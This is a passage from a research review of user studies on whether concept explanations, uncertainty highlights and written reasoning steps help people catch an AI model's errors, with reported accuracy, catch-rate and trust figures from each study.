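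Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is difficult, the concepts are objective and people use the option to edit them. Those conditions fit the results for overall accuracy but not for catching errors, where the only significant gain over the label alone came on the familiar task, with the more subjective concepts and no editing. This is possibly because people already know what an ordinary email looks like, so they can disagree when the model reports a problem alert in a harmless message. People who had just been introduced to two species of sparrow were less sure of their own judgement and may have used the concepts mainly as a reason to agree.

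### Do people correct the concepts?

Editing ought to help most on birds, where accurate concepts should nearly always produce the right label. People targeted their edits well there, changing 33% of the concepts that the encoder had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right, compared with 22% and 9% on emails. But they still left two thirds of the encoder's mistakes on birds uncorrected. About a third of the people who could edit never did, 31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on birds.

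When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited, accuracy on birds in the editable arm rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only arm's 79% (p = 0.049). They attribute the rise mainly to greater resistance to wrong labels, because accuracy on those items rose from 60% to 65%. But only a fifth of the items had wrong labels, so that improvement adds one point to overall accuracy, while the smaller rise on correct labels, from 89% to 91%, adds 1.6 points. In the supplementary analysis, the editors' advantage over the label-only arm was significant when the model was right (p = 0.031) but not when it was wrong.

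People who choose to edit may also be more motivated than people who don't, in which case they would have done better with any display. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole gain, since excluding people who didn't edit from the email task produced no comparable improvement. This is only weak reassurance, because effort may matter more on an unfamiliar task. Comparing everyone by the arm they were assigned to avoids the problem, and gives 83% for editable concepts and 79% for the label alone, a non-significant difference (p = 0.64).

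People were also more accurate on birds when they edited at least one concept (88%) than when they edited none (79%). Here too, it is unclear whether editing caused the difference. Someone who notices that a bird has stripes is likely both to edit that concept and to name the right species, even if editing doesn't help.

Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three AI arms in either study, so concepts did not measurably increase trust in the model. However, people who edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a human novice. Seeing the model miss a concept, such as a white throat, may lower people's opinion of it.

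Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had earlier tested editable concepts on dermatologists and on people playing blackjack. Twelve doctors and trainees each diagnosed ten skin photographs with a model that was right on seven of them. The concepts were clinical terms such as "plaque" and "scale", and participants could adjust the strength of each one with a slider. Seven of the twelve used the sliders. They made 93 changes, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis, so the model often gave little weight to the features the doctors cared about.

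The doctors' diagnoses matched the model's original answer in 77.5% of cases, but that answer was right in only 70%, so they must have accepted at least a quarter of the model's wrong answers. Doctors agreed with the model less often in cases where they had moved a slider (66%) than in the others (82%). Furby and colleagues infer that editing helped doctors adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy. But the doctors could easily have moved the sliders because they already doubted the diagnosis. The study had no label-only arm to settle the question.

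The blackjack study had 104 players in eight groups of 13. Four groups had a model with about 99% test accuracy, and the other four had one with about 81%. The concepts described the cards, for example the total in the player's hand.

| Players' accuracy | Move only | Move with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model | 78.1% | 81.4% |

Across both models, seeing concepts made players more accurate (p = 0.042) and more likely to agree with the suggested moves (p = 0.036). Both tests were one-tailed, which makes significance easier to reach. Among players who had the less accurate model, seeing its concepts raised agreement from 70% to 74%. Furby and colleagues don't report how often players rejected bad suggestions, so the accuracy gain could come entirely from accepting good ones. Players who edited concepts were not significantly more accurate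 than those who could have edited but didn't (p = 0.195).

### Concepts and heatmaps

No study appears to have compared how many of the same wrong predictions people catch when they see named concepts and when they see a heatmap or word highlights, but two experiments come close.

In the dermatology study, half of the doctors saw heatmaps of the important parts of the image in addition to the editable concepts. Their accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for those who saw concepts alone, but with six doctors in each group the difference was not significant (p = 0.09, one-tailed). The two groups agreed with the model almost equally often. The study tested whether adding heatmaps to concepts helps, but not which of the two works better alone.

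The other paper, *HIVE* (2022) by Kim, Meister and colleagues, is older and much larger, with 950 people across 19 small studies. It compared heatmaps with prototypes, which are pieces of training photographs that a model treats as typical of a species. A prototype explanation might match the wing in a new photograph with a wing from a training photograph. Like a concept, a prototype points to a recognisable part, but it has no name, so the viewer has to guess which property the model has matched.

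In one task, people saw one prediction about a bird with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The display left out the species names so that people had to rely on the explanation. Each row comes from 50 people.

| Explanation | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 33% | 28% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 42% | 24% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 46% | 27% |
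| ProtoTree (prototypes in a decision tree) | 37% | 34% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every type of explanation. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to accept what an explanation seems to support. The study can't show that the explanations caused this, because it had no comparison group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the names were hidden.

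The results don't favour either form. The gap between the two columns is 18 points for BagNet and 20 for ProtoPNet, but only 5 for GradCAM and 3 for ProtoTree, so each form has one fairly informative method and one that is nearly useless. The four methods also explained different models, which made different mistakes.

In a harder task, people saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one. Chance accuracy was 25%. When the model had classified the photograph correctly, people chose correctly 71% of the time with GradCAM heatmaps and 46% with BagNet heatmaps. When the model was wrong, these figures dropped to 26% and 32%. The heatmaps therefore helped people choose the correct answer mainly when the model was right.

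People's ratings of how alike two parts looked also differed from the models'. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was only 0.06. An overseer who thinks two wings look similar may accept a match that the model based on something else. Named concepts reduce this ambiguity as long as the names are accurate.

Despite these results, people liked having explanations. On average, they would give up explanations only if the model without them was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, with the larger margin for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving.

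### How many concepts can people check?

To catch an error through a concept, a person has to look at the input and notice that the concept is wrong. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how well people recognize concepts by asking 125 people to mark which ones from a list were present in photographs of scenes. One group saw example images instead of concepts.

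| Concepts listed | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

People spent more time on each image when the list of concepts was longer, but less time on each concept, 2.2 seconds with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. Even with eight concepts listed, they missed more than a quarter of those in the image.

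Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts, and other researchers often repeat the figure. It comes mostly from what people said they preferred. When people chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% wanted 64. The recognition results don't show a threshold at 32, because performance had already fallen at 16 concepts and nobody had to check a list longer than 32. The sensible limit for catching errors may be much lower. Bogani and colleagues used six concepts, partly because of the Ramaswamy study.

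More concepts didn't help people predict the model's answers either. The concepts they marked pointed to the model's answer about 64% of the time, whether the list had 8, 16 or 32 entries. People who saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts predicted the answer 60% of the time and took only 11.6 seconds per image. Longer lists therefore seem unlikely to help people catch the model's errors.

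### Concepts that are too broad or too narrow

Some explanations show a concept as a set of similar pictures and leave the viewer to work out what they have in common. An overseer then has to judge whether the model has grouped the right things together. If the group is too broad, the model may ignore something important, and if it is too narrow, the model may depend on an irrelevant detail and fail when that detail changes.

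Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people notice such problems. Thirty-three participants saw 60 photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" from a simulated AI. They first said whether the verdict was correct. They then saw five pictures that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised, and rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

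Suppose the photograph showed a person walking on the tracks. The five pictures could match it in different ways.

| Concept | The five pictures show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | people doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | people walking in various places | 39.9 |
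| Irrelevant | people in similar clothes | 31.9 |

People clearly noticed when the pictures lost the connection with the tracks. But they rated the generalisation below the precise match and about the same as a concept that consistently showed the wrong action, so they didn't distinguish a useful abstraction from a systematic mistake. Müller had expected them to value the generalisation, because an AI that has learned "being on tracks" should recognise danger in new situations. Their ratings may still be reasonable, since standing and walking can carry different risks, and it isn't obvious that an AI should ignore the difference.

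The ratings depended heavily on whether people agreed with the AI's verdict. They gave it 44 to 51 points when they agreed, even if its concept was only about clothing, and 33 to 41 points when they disagreed, even if its concept was precise. A model that reaches the right verdict from someone's jacket will fail when the jacket changes, so an overseer who wants to prevent future errors should worry more about that model than these raters appeared to.

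A follow-up, *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), looked at concepts that are too narrow. The five pictures either kept or varied the original photograph's background and the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action. All the photographs came from one railway testing site, where the background had no bearing on the danger. If all five pictures shared the original's background, this was a sign that the AI was relying on it. An instruction video had warned the 59 participants that pictures can be too similar and that the AI might then fail on new images.

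| Feature | Rating when kept | Rating when varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People should have rated the AI lower when the background stayed the same than when it varied, but they rated it about the same (p = 0.10). Of the 59 people, 40 showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the repeated background and five preferred the varied one. When the AI got the distance and direction wrong but kept the action, people rated it higher if it also kept the background, so they rewarded it for relying on scenery instead of the things that make a situation dangerous.

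Müller and Klausing suspect that people answered an easier question, whether the features in the pictures matter for danger. The background doesn't, so they ignored it, even though its repetition was the warning sign. Similarly, a participant in the word-highlight study dismissed a red full stop because punctuation seemed unimportant.

Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which concept explanations did help people find a model's biases. Those biases involved features that a small image can isolate, such as a watermark on a medical scan. A repeated background is harder to notice because viewers focus on the person in front of it, and a real model's bias towards, say, sunny weather would be harder still to notice.

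Neither railway study measured how often people caught the model's errors. In both, participants judged the model's prediction before they saw any concepts, so the concepts could not change that judgment. Most participants were not railway or AI experts, and the researchers assembled the explanations by hand.

### When the concepts themselves are wrong

Wrong concepts can lead people to reject a correct label. Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect in bird photographs that the model had classified correctly. Among people who could see the concepts but not edit them, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72. People who could edit the concepts showed no such decline, and the difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042). This is only weak evidence that editing prevents people from rejecting correct labels, because the effect in the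 first group was not significant by itself and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

Some of the encoder's concepts were very unreliable. On the test emails, it found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply. The model still classified 92% of emails correctly because it relied on other concepts. But an overseer who reads a request to open an attachment and sees "attachment interaction" in grey may reasonably start to distrust a correct label.

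Concept names can also be misleading. The researchers trained the encoder on the bird dataset's label for a brown crown, which refers to the colour of the top of the head. They then renamed it "crested head" and told participants that it meant a tuft of raised feathers. They also renamed a label for the colour of the nape "warm-coloured eyebrow". The new names were meant to be easier to understand, but the encoder had never learned to detect crests or eyebrows. A participant who looked for a crest and found none might "correct" a concept that the encoder had detected properly.

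This shows the limits of faithfulness in a concept bottleneck model. The predictor uses the displayed concepts, so the step from concepts to prediction is faithful by design. But the design doesn't guarantee that the encoder's "striped chest" concept responds to stripes rather than to the grass where striped birds tend to sit.

Many concept explanations have a further weakness, because they describe an ordinary model that never had to use concepts. Researchers run the model on a separate set of labelled images and look for concepts that correlate with its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the choice of images can change the explanation completely. The concepts behind a model's label "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when they used one set of images, but were a plaything and a road when they used another.

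They also found that many of the concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. One explanation accounted for the label "bathroom" with a toilet, a shower, a countertop, a bathtub and a screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than the bathroom. It is therefore doubtful that the model identified the room by first finding the toilet. An overseer who checks for a toilet may be checking something the model did not use.

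Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a way to measure this problem for methods that discover concepts inside a trained model. The family includes sparse autoencoders, which researchers also use to find concepts in large language models. Their test asks whether someone could reconstruct the model's output from the explanation by simple addition. For class i, the reconstructed output is

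ŷ(i) = Σ α(i,k) × p(k)

where p(k) is the strength of concept k in the image, α(i,k) is its stated importance for the class, and the sum covers all the concepts. Suppose an explanation gives "stripes" a strength of 0.9 and an importance of 2.0 for the class zebra, and gives "hooves" 0.5 and 1.0. The concepts account for 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.3. If the model's real output for zebra is 2.4, the explanation is nearly complete. If it is 5.0, more than half of the output comes from something the overseer can't see. Kumar and Ahuja make this comparison for every class, since an explanation may fit the winning class and badly misrepresent the alternatives.

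They then checked whether existing measures of faithfulness could detect bad explanations. One measure doesn't use the importance values, so it still gave a perfect score after they replaced those values with random numbers. Another trains a small network to reconstruct the model's output from the concepts. By one of its scores, an explanation made of random concepts matched the model's top answer 98% of the time, while an explanation that reproduced the model exactly matched it only 9% of the time. The simple sum avoided both failures. When they applied it to current methods, many explanations that look convincing turned out to be unfaithful.

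The benchmark covers only the last layer of image models and doesn't include concept bottleneck models, which replace the original model instead of describing it. It had no human participants, so it doesn't measure how many errors people miss because of unfaithful concepts. But if a model chose "zebra" because of the savannah behind the animal and the explanation lists stripes and hooves, an overseer can confirm both concepts and still have no warning that the model may label a horse on a savannah as a zebra.

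## Does it matter at what level a language model's uncertainty is shown?

One experiment compared uncertainty cues, which estimate how likely an output is to be wrong, at the level of words, reasoning steps and whole answers. Word-level cues made people agree with the model more often and step-level cues made them check other sources less, but no level helped people catch more errors. How well the cues match real errors seems to matter more than the level at which they are shown, although even accurate cues have sometimes failed to help.

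### How each cue is made

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Villavicencio and colleagues turned the probability p of the token that the model wrote into an uncertainty of 1 − p. If a word consisted of n tokens, they averaged the logarithms of the probabilities first:

u(word) = 1 − exp[ (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n ]

Suppose a model writes "listeria" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The average natural logarithm of these is −0.34, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71, so the display shows an uncertainty of 29%. The probability of writing all three tokens is 0.36, which would give an uncertainty of 64%. Averaging keeps long words from looking uncertain merely because they contain more tokens, but it can hide one very uncertain token.

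Both figures measure doubt about wording, not facts. A model that could equally well write "usually" or "generally" gives each a low probability, even if the sentence is true either way. It may also give a high probability to a wrong dose that appears often in its training data, and that dose will look reliable.

For the other two levels, Villavicencio and colleagues asked the model to state its uncertainty as a percentage. The whole-answer cue was a single percentage. For the step-level cue, the model divided its response into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and gave each a percentage. A published method then adjusted these figures and combined them into a score for the central claim. Stated percentages can express uncertainty about facts instead of wording, but models tend to be overconfident. The researchers wanted to test cues as current systems produce them, so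 they did not select answers with good cues.

### Words, steps and whole answers

The 192 participants lived in the US and did not work in medicine, and most had a university degree. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared GPT-4o-mini answers, four of which were wrong. They could open the links in an answer or search Google from the same page. One group saw no uncertainty cue, and the other three each saw the same answers with one type of cue. The table's first two columns are derived from the published accuracy figures, and the last two come from the researchers' statistical models.

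| Cue | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Agreement with the model | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 18% | 67% | 4.25 |
| Word | 42% | 12% | 73% | 4.16 |
| Step | 49% | 18% | 67% | 3.96 |
| Whole answer | 44% | 23% | 66% | 4.09 |

Word-level cues significantly raised agreement with the model, but cues at the other two levels did not. People who saw word-level cues accepted more wrong answers and more right ones. Their discernment (d′) was about 1.0, the same as without cues, so the cues seem only to have made them more willing to accept the model's answers. With the whole-answer score, d′ was about 0.6, because people caught fewer errors and rejected more correct answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

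The lower catch rate with word-level cues is less certain than the rise in agreement. The gap between 53% and 42% would have a p-value of about 0.03 if every judgement were independent, but it is about 0.09 with the correlation the researchers assumed when planning the study. The gap is also only six points in their statistical model, and they found no significant evidence that any cue affected wrong answers differently from right ones.

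People's confidence in the model's answers barely differed between the groups, at 3.62 out of 5 with word-level cues and 3.58 without cues. A study that measured only trust would have missed the change in agreement.

The results are more worrying when split by whether the model was right. A useful cue should widen the gap between people's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, but the gap was narrower in all three groups with cues. Without cues, average confidence in the model was 4.20 when it was right and 2.80 when it was wrong, a gap of 1.40 points. The gap was 0.96 with word-level cues, 0.82 with the whole-answer score and 0.57 with step-level cues. The researchers found no significant interaction between cue and correctness, so these differences could be due to chance.

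Whole-answer and step-level cues significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not help them catch more errors. People who saw step-level cues also checked less. They clicked on links an average of 0.32 times per question, compared with 0.56 without cues, and searched the web 0.25 times, compared with 0.34. Twelve of the 48 people in this group said they had not checked the answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the word group. One explained that the AI had already summarised the key information.

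However, nearly all of the reduction in web searches came on questions that the model had answered correctly. The search rate on those questions was 15% with step-level cues and 27% without, compared with 32% and 33% on wrong answers. The step-level display may therefore have helped people reserve searches for the answers that needed them. Clicks on the model's own links fell sharply even on wrong answers, though some of those links were broken or irrelevant. Because the catch rates were similar, the evidence doesn't show that the reduced checking did harm.

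These results can't isolate the effect of level, because the estimation method and the display changed with it. The researchers attribute this to practical constraints. They chose stated percentages for the steps because people in pilot studies found them easier to understand. They also reviewed the answers to remove obvious conflicts, such as a low overall uncertainty alongside high uncertainty for every step. But they point out that a program can average token probabilities over a reasoning step or a whole answer. A study could therefore use one estimation method at all three levels and show every score in shades of red.

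### Colouring terms or phrases

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, came closer to changing only the unit. They ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer with some false statements, and a source text they could assume was accurate. The researchers then marked the answer with factuality scores, which show how well each part agrees with the source. These marks flag errors rather than estimate the model's own uncertainty.

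Each participant rated six designs. The designs showed scores for either terms or phrases, and one wrong term lowered the score of the whole phrase. At each level, one design coloured every unit from red to green, one coloured only the units scoring below 0.5, and one printed the numerical scores with coloured underlines. The table averages the ratings over these three displays.

| Average rating (1–7) | No marks | Terms | Phrases |
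|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first experiment | 2.63 | 3.54 | 3.25 |
| Trust, second experiment | 2.75 | 3.15 | 3.53 |
| Ease of checking, first experiment | 4.29 | 4.64 | 4.55 |
| Ease of checking, second experiment | 4.81 | 4.08 | 4.71 |

Unit size significantly affected trust in both experiments, but in opposite directions. Ratings of ease were similarly inconsistent, and Do and colleagues suggest that the number of marked terms may explain why. The first experiment's answer, about Beyoncé's films, had only ten. The second experiment used a medical answer with 17 and an answer about a personnel question with 39, which may have overwhelmed people. If so, the best unit size depends on how much of an answer the display has to mark.

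People preferred the design that coloured every phrase. In the second experiment, its average rank was 2.6 out of 7, significantly better than any other design. The paper also recommends it as easier to check than plain text, but the difference in ratings was significant only in the first experiment (4.74 versus 4.29), not in the second (5.03 versus 4.81, p = 0.27). Everyone also saw the plain version first, then reread the same answer in each design, so they may have found checking easier because they already knew where the mistakes were.

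Neither experiment has a catch rate, because participants didn't have to accept, reject or correct anything. Trust rose in the first experiment even though about half of the answer was wrong. This may be reasonable, because participants were asked how much they trusted the AI system, and a system that marks its own errors may deserve more trust than one that doesn't. But an overseer who trusts the marks this way will probably miss unmarked errors. Do and colleagues tested only marks that they had prepared knowing the right answer.

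They also suggest that the marks helped people adjust their trust to the right level. People who had rated the unmarked answer as accurate lowered their trust after seeing the marks, and everyone else raised it. This could have happened without the marks, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time. Only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had rated the unmarked answer as accurate.

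### Marking errors or hiding them

A system that can identify doubtful statements could highlight them or remove them. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested both options on 148 employees of their company, who read short biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, a biography contained 34 factual claims, 43% of them wrong. After reading each of four biographies, participants judged whether one claim about the person was correct, and they could check the relevant Wikipedia page.

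| What the display did | Judgements correct | Opened Wikipedia | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the text unmarked | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Highlighted wrong claims | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Highlighted correct claims | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Removed wrong claims | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Made wrong claims vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

The highlighting used labels from human fact-checkers, which made it far more accurate than most automatic highlighting, but people who saw wrong claims highlighted did no better than those who saw plain text. The drop from 78% to 66% could easily be due to chance, as could the drop in visits to Wikipedia. If both drops are real, people may have checked less because they assumed the system had already checked the claims, and they may not have understood that an orange highlight meant a claim was false.

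Removing wrong claims or making them vague led to significantly more correct judgements than highlighting them. People also accepted significantly fewer false claims when the biography was vague than when it highlighted errors. But these results don't show that hiding errors makes people better overseers, because people can't catch an error that is no longer in the text. To reject a false claim, they only had to notice that the biography didn't support it. Removing errors or making them vague also made the AI's output more accurate, which probably explains why people trusted it more.

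In ordinary use, a program would have to predict which claims are wrong. Any error it missed would remain in a text that looked free of errors, and an overseer would not see what the program had removed unless the display marked the gaps. Do and Geyer warn that their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions in which human oversight is essential.

Highlighting errors raised trust in the experiments by Do and colleagues but not in this study. Participants in those experiments rated marked and unmarked versions of the same answer one after another, whereas each participant in this study saw only one kind of display. People who compare displays directly may rate one higher because it has a feature the previous one lacked.

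### Marks that match the errors

The code-completion study by Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the accuracy of the highlights but kept them all at the token level. It highlighted either low-probability tokens or tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters across the three programs.

With the edit-based highlights, participants changed or deleted 65% of the marked tokens. People without highlights changed 47% of the same tokens, so the marks apparently prompted extra changes. With the probability-based highlights, participants changed 26% of the marked tokens, compared with 23% without highlights. Highlighting alone therefore had little effect on what people edited, and the marked tokens also had to look worth changing.

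The benefit for the finished programs is less clear. People's code passed 50% of the software tests with edit-based highlights, 38% with none and 30% with probability-based highlights, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.145). People had ten minutes per program, and many ran out of time. Those with edit-based highlights finished about a minute sooner than those with probability-based ones, a significant difference. They also finished sooner than those without highlights, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.066).

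Even ideal highlights can't mark code that is missing. One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The edit-based highlight marked that zero. Deleting it made the code pass all the tests, but the program still failed in a case they didn't cover. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted the code in that state, as did two of the eleven without highlights. Those numbers are too small to show a difference, but several participants told the researchers they assumed unmarked code was correct.

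Vasconcelos and colleagues also showed participants a mock-up with one score for the whole program. Most disliked it because they would still have to look for the bug unless the score was 100%. One said a low score would make them discard the code and start again. Some suggested a score for each line or block, which would narrow the search without colouring too much of the screen. The participants didn't try these alternatives on real code, so their comments are only opinions about what would help them catch errors.

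More accurate uncertainty cues can also help when they appear in a written explanation. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) tested explanations of answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured people's confidence in the answers, so it doesn't show whether they would have rejected more of the wrong ones.

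Professional translators gained much less from accurate marks. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no marks, and three saw marks on words or phrases that might need changing. The most reliable marks showed where at least two of three other translators had changed the same text, much like the edit-based highlights for code. Another group's marks came from a program trained on errors annotated by people. The last group saw marks on the words whose probabilities varied most when the translation model was run ten times with random parts of the network switched off.

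None of the marks made translators consistently faster. Speed depended more on the individual translator and the type of text. Two thirds of the translators who had used marks were slower with them than without them on medical abstracts, some taking twice as long, but two thirds were faster with them on social media posts, some by a factor of three. Overall, the human-made marks differed only modestly from the automatic ones, which Sarti and colleagues see as a sign of a gap between how accurate marks are and how useful they are to professionals.

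To see how thoroughly the translators edited, the researchers also planted 13 serious errors in the texts, such as a negated statement or a changed number. Most of these errors were marked in all three versions. Six translators worked with each version, giving 78 chances per version to catch a planted error. Even if those chances were independent, a comparison between two versions could reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more, so the study is better suited to measuring speed than catch rates.

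Phrase highlights helped bilingual speakers find errors in translations, but those people only had to judge a translation. Sarti's translators had to edit it and would have read every sentence closely anyway. Highlights may help most when people would otherwise skim.

Accurate marks can at least direct attention. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals developed film and story ideas with an AI that quoted from research documents. A program compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one or red for a weak one. The researchers later checked all 84 yellow and red quotations and confirmed that 79 were wrong. The 18 people who hovered over both low- and high-confidence quotations hovered an average of 3.2 times over each low-confidence quotation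 and 0.9 times over each high-confidence one.

The paper also reports six times as many hovers over citations with the coloured underlines as without them, but this greatly overstates the increase in checking because the underlines gave people more to hover over. In the plain version, people could hover only over small numbered badges, and did so about 90 times in total. In the coloured version, they hovered over badges 30 times and over underlines 525 times. People using the coloured version opened the source documents 2.6 times each on average, compared with 1.8 in the plain version. This increase was not significant (p = 0.26), but their trust in the system rose significantly. Xu and colleagues did not measure how many false quotations people left in their work.

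### Why smaller units need more accurate cues

The evidence suggests that the accuracy of an uncertainty mark matters more than the level at which it is shown, but this rests mostly on the code study, which had only 30 participants. The results from Do and Geyer and from Sarti and colleagues show that accuracy alone isn't enough, because people also have to understand the mark and learn something from it that they would not have noticed themselves.

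Level still matters because a cue that marks smaller units needs a lower false alarm rate. Suppose a correct answer has 150 words in five reasoning steps, and a program wrongly marks 1% of correct units. If its mistakes are independent, the answer has a 95% chance of showing no marks at step level but only a 22% chance at word level. To keep 90% of such answers free of marks, the program could wrongly mark about 2% of correct steps but only 0.07% of correct words, a rate about 30 times lower. One programmer who saw probability-based highlights every two or three lines called them noise and ignored them all.

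Automatic cues can be far less accurate than that. *HoT* (2025) tests a method that makes a language model highlight the facts it uses in its reasoning. A second model rated its own confidence in each highlight, and gave a low rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. If the first model were right 80% of the time and made the same number of highlights in every answer, nearly two thirds of the low ratings would be in correct answers. Xu's underlines were much more reliable because it is easier to check whether a quotation appears in a document than whether a claim is true.

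Some errors also don't fit any single unit of text. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed doubtful in long answers from a language model. The participants highlighted words, sentences and whole passages, and were often unsure how much to include. Sometimes each part seemed plausible, but they doubted that the parts fitted together. One reader noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. Marking either date would not explain the problem, and a low score for the whole answer would not show where it was.

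Mei and colleagues then built a display that marks passages of different sizes, puts the most important first, and adds reasons for doubt and possible responses. In their study, 18 people checked answers more efficiently with this display than with ordinary confidence cues and found the work less demanding. The reasons and suggested responses could explain that improvement as easily as the varied passage sizes.

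## Do written reasoning steps help people find the mistake?

Written reasoning has not reliably helped people catch wrong answers. In an experiment with 308 people, a short justification led them to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Students noticed and located more errors when an interface laid out each step of a solution, but the interface also added summaries and colours. There is very little evidence on whether people can then correct the error.

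### From a bare answer to steps people can check

Chatbots usually explain their answers in prose, even when nobody asks them to. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that this comes from training on human preferences, because people tend to favour detailed responses. Many models also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. According to *When the Chain Breaks*, in March 2026 the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users a summary of these steps, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the original text.

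These explanations vary in how finely they divide the reasoning. Suppose a bathroom floor has ten 6-inch tiles along its width and twenty along its length, and someone asks for its area in square feet. The table shows an invented wrong answer at four levels of detail.

| Level | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 100 square feet |
| Short justification | The floor has 200 tiles, which together cover 100 square feet. |
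| Chain of steps | 10 × 20 = 200 tiles. Each tile is half a foot long and half a foot wide. So each tile covers half a square foot. 200 × ½ = 100 square feet. |
| Steps laid out for checking | The same four steps in separate boxes, with arrows from each step to the steps that use its result |

A tile with half-foot sides covers a quarter of a square foot, so the floor measures 50 square feet. An overseer who rejects the answer has noticed the error. Locating it means identifying the claim that each tile covers half a square foot, and correcting it means replacing the half with a quarter and recalculating. An overseer who sees only the answer can notice the error by calculating the area independently. The short justification skips the faulty step, so a reader can't locate the error there.

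### Short justifications, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues asked each of their 308 participants eight yes-or-no factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional language model, half of them wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of supporting detail written by ChatGPT, with three clickable sources, or with both the paragraph and the sources. In the table, the catch rate is the published accuracy on wrong answers, and the false alarm rate is calculated from the accuracy on right ones.

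| Display | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The catch rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. People who saw only the answer rejected right answers more often than wrong ones.

Without sources, adding an explanation lowered the catch rate from 21.8% to 17.2%, a drop that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15 on a simple test). But explanations also lowered the catch rate when sources were present, and across both comparisons it fell from 27% to 20% (p ≈ 0.006 on the same test). Explanations reduced false alarms, so overall accuracy without sources rose from 44.5% to 47.7% even though people accepted more errors.

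People could not tell good explanations from bad ones. When there were no sources, they rated the explanations for right answers 5.52 out of 7 and those for wrong answers 5.51. Adding explanations also cut the share of wrong answers that people wanted to ask a follow-up question about from 65% to 28%.

Sources raised the catch rate by ten points when there was no explanation, and also reduced false alarms. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the gain in catches. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source. People who clicked caught 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't click, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were real and relevant, so the result may not hold for a chatbot that cites poor ones.

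Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). They rejected 27% when they saw no explanation, so they caught errors about as often with a contradictory explanation as with none, and less often with a consistent one. Even when the explanation contradicted the answer, people accepted about 70% of the wrong answers. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

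### A full trace or a summary

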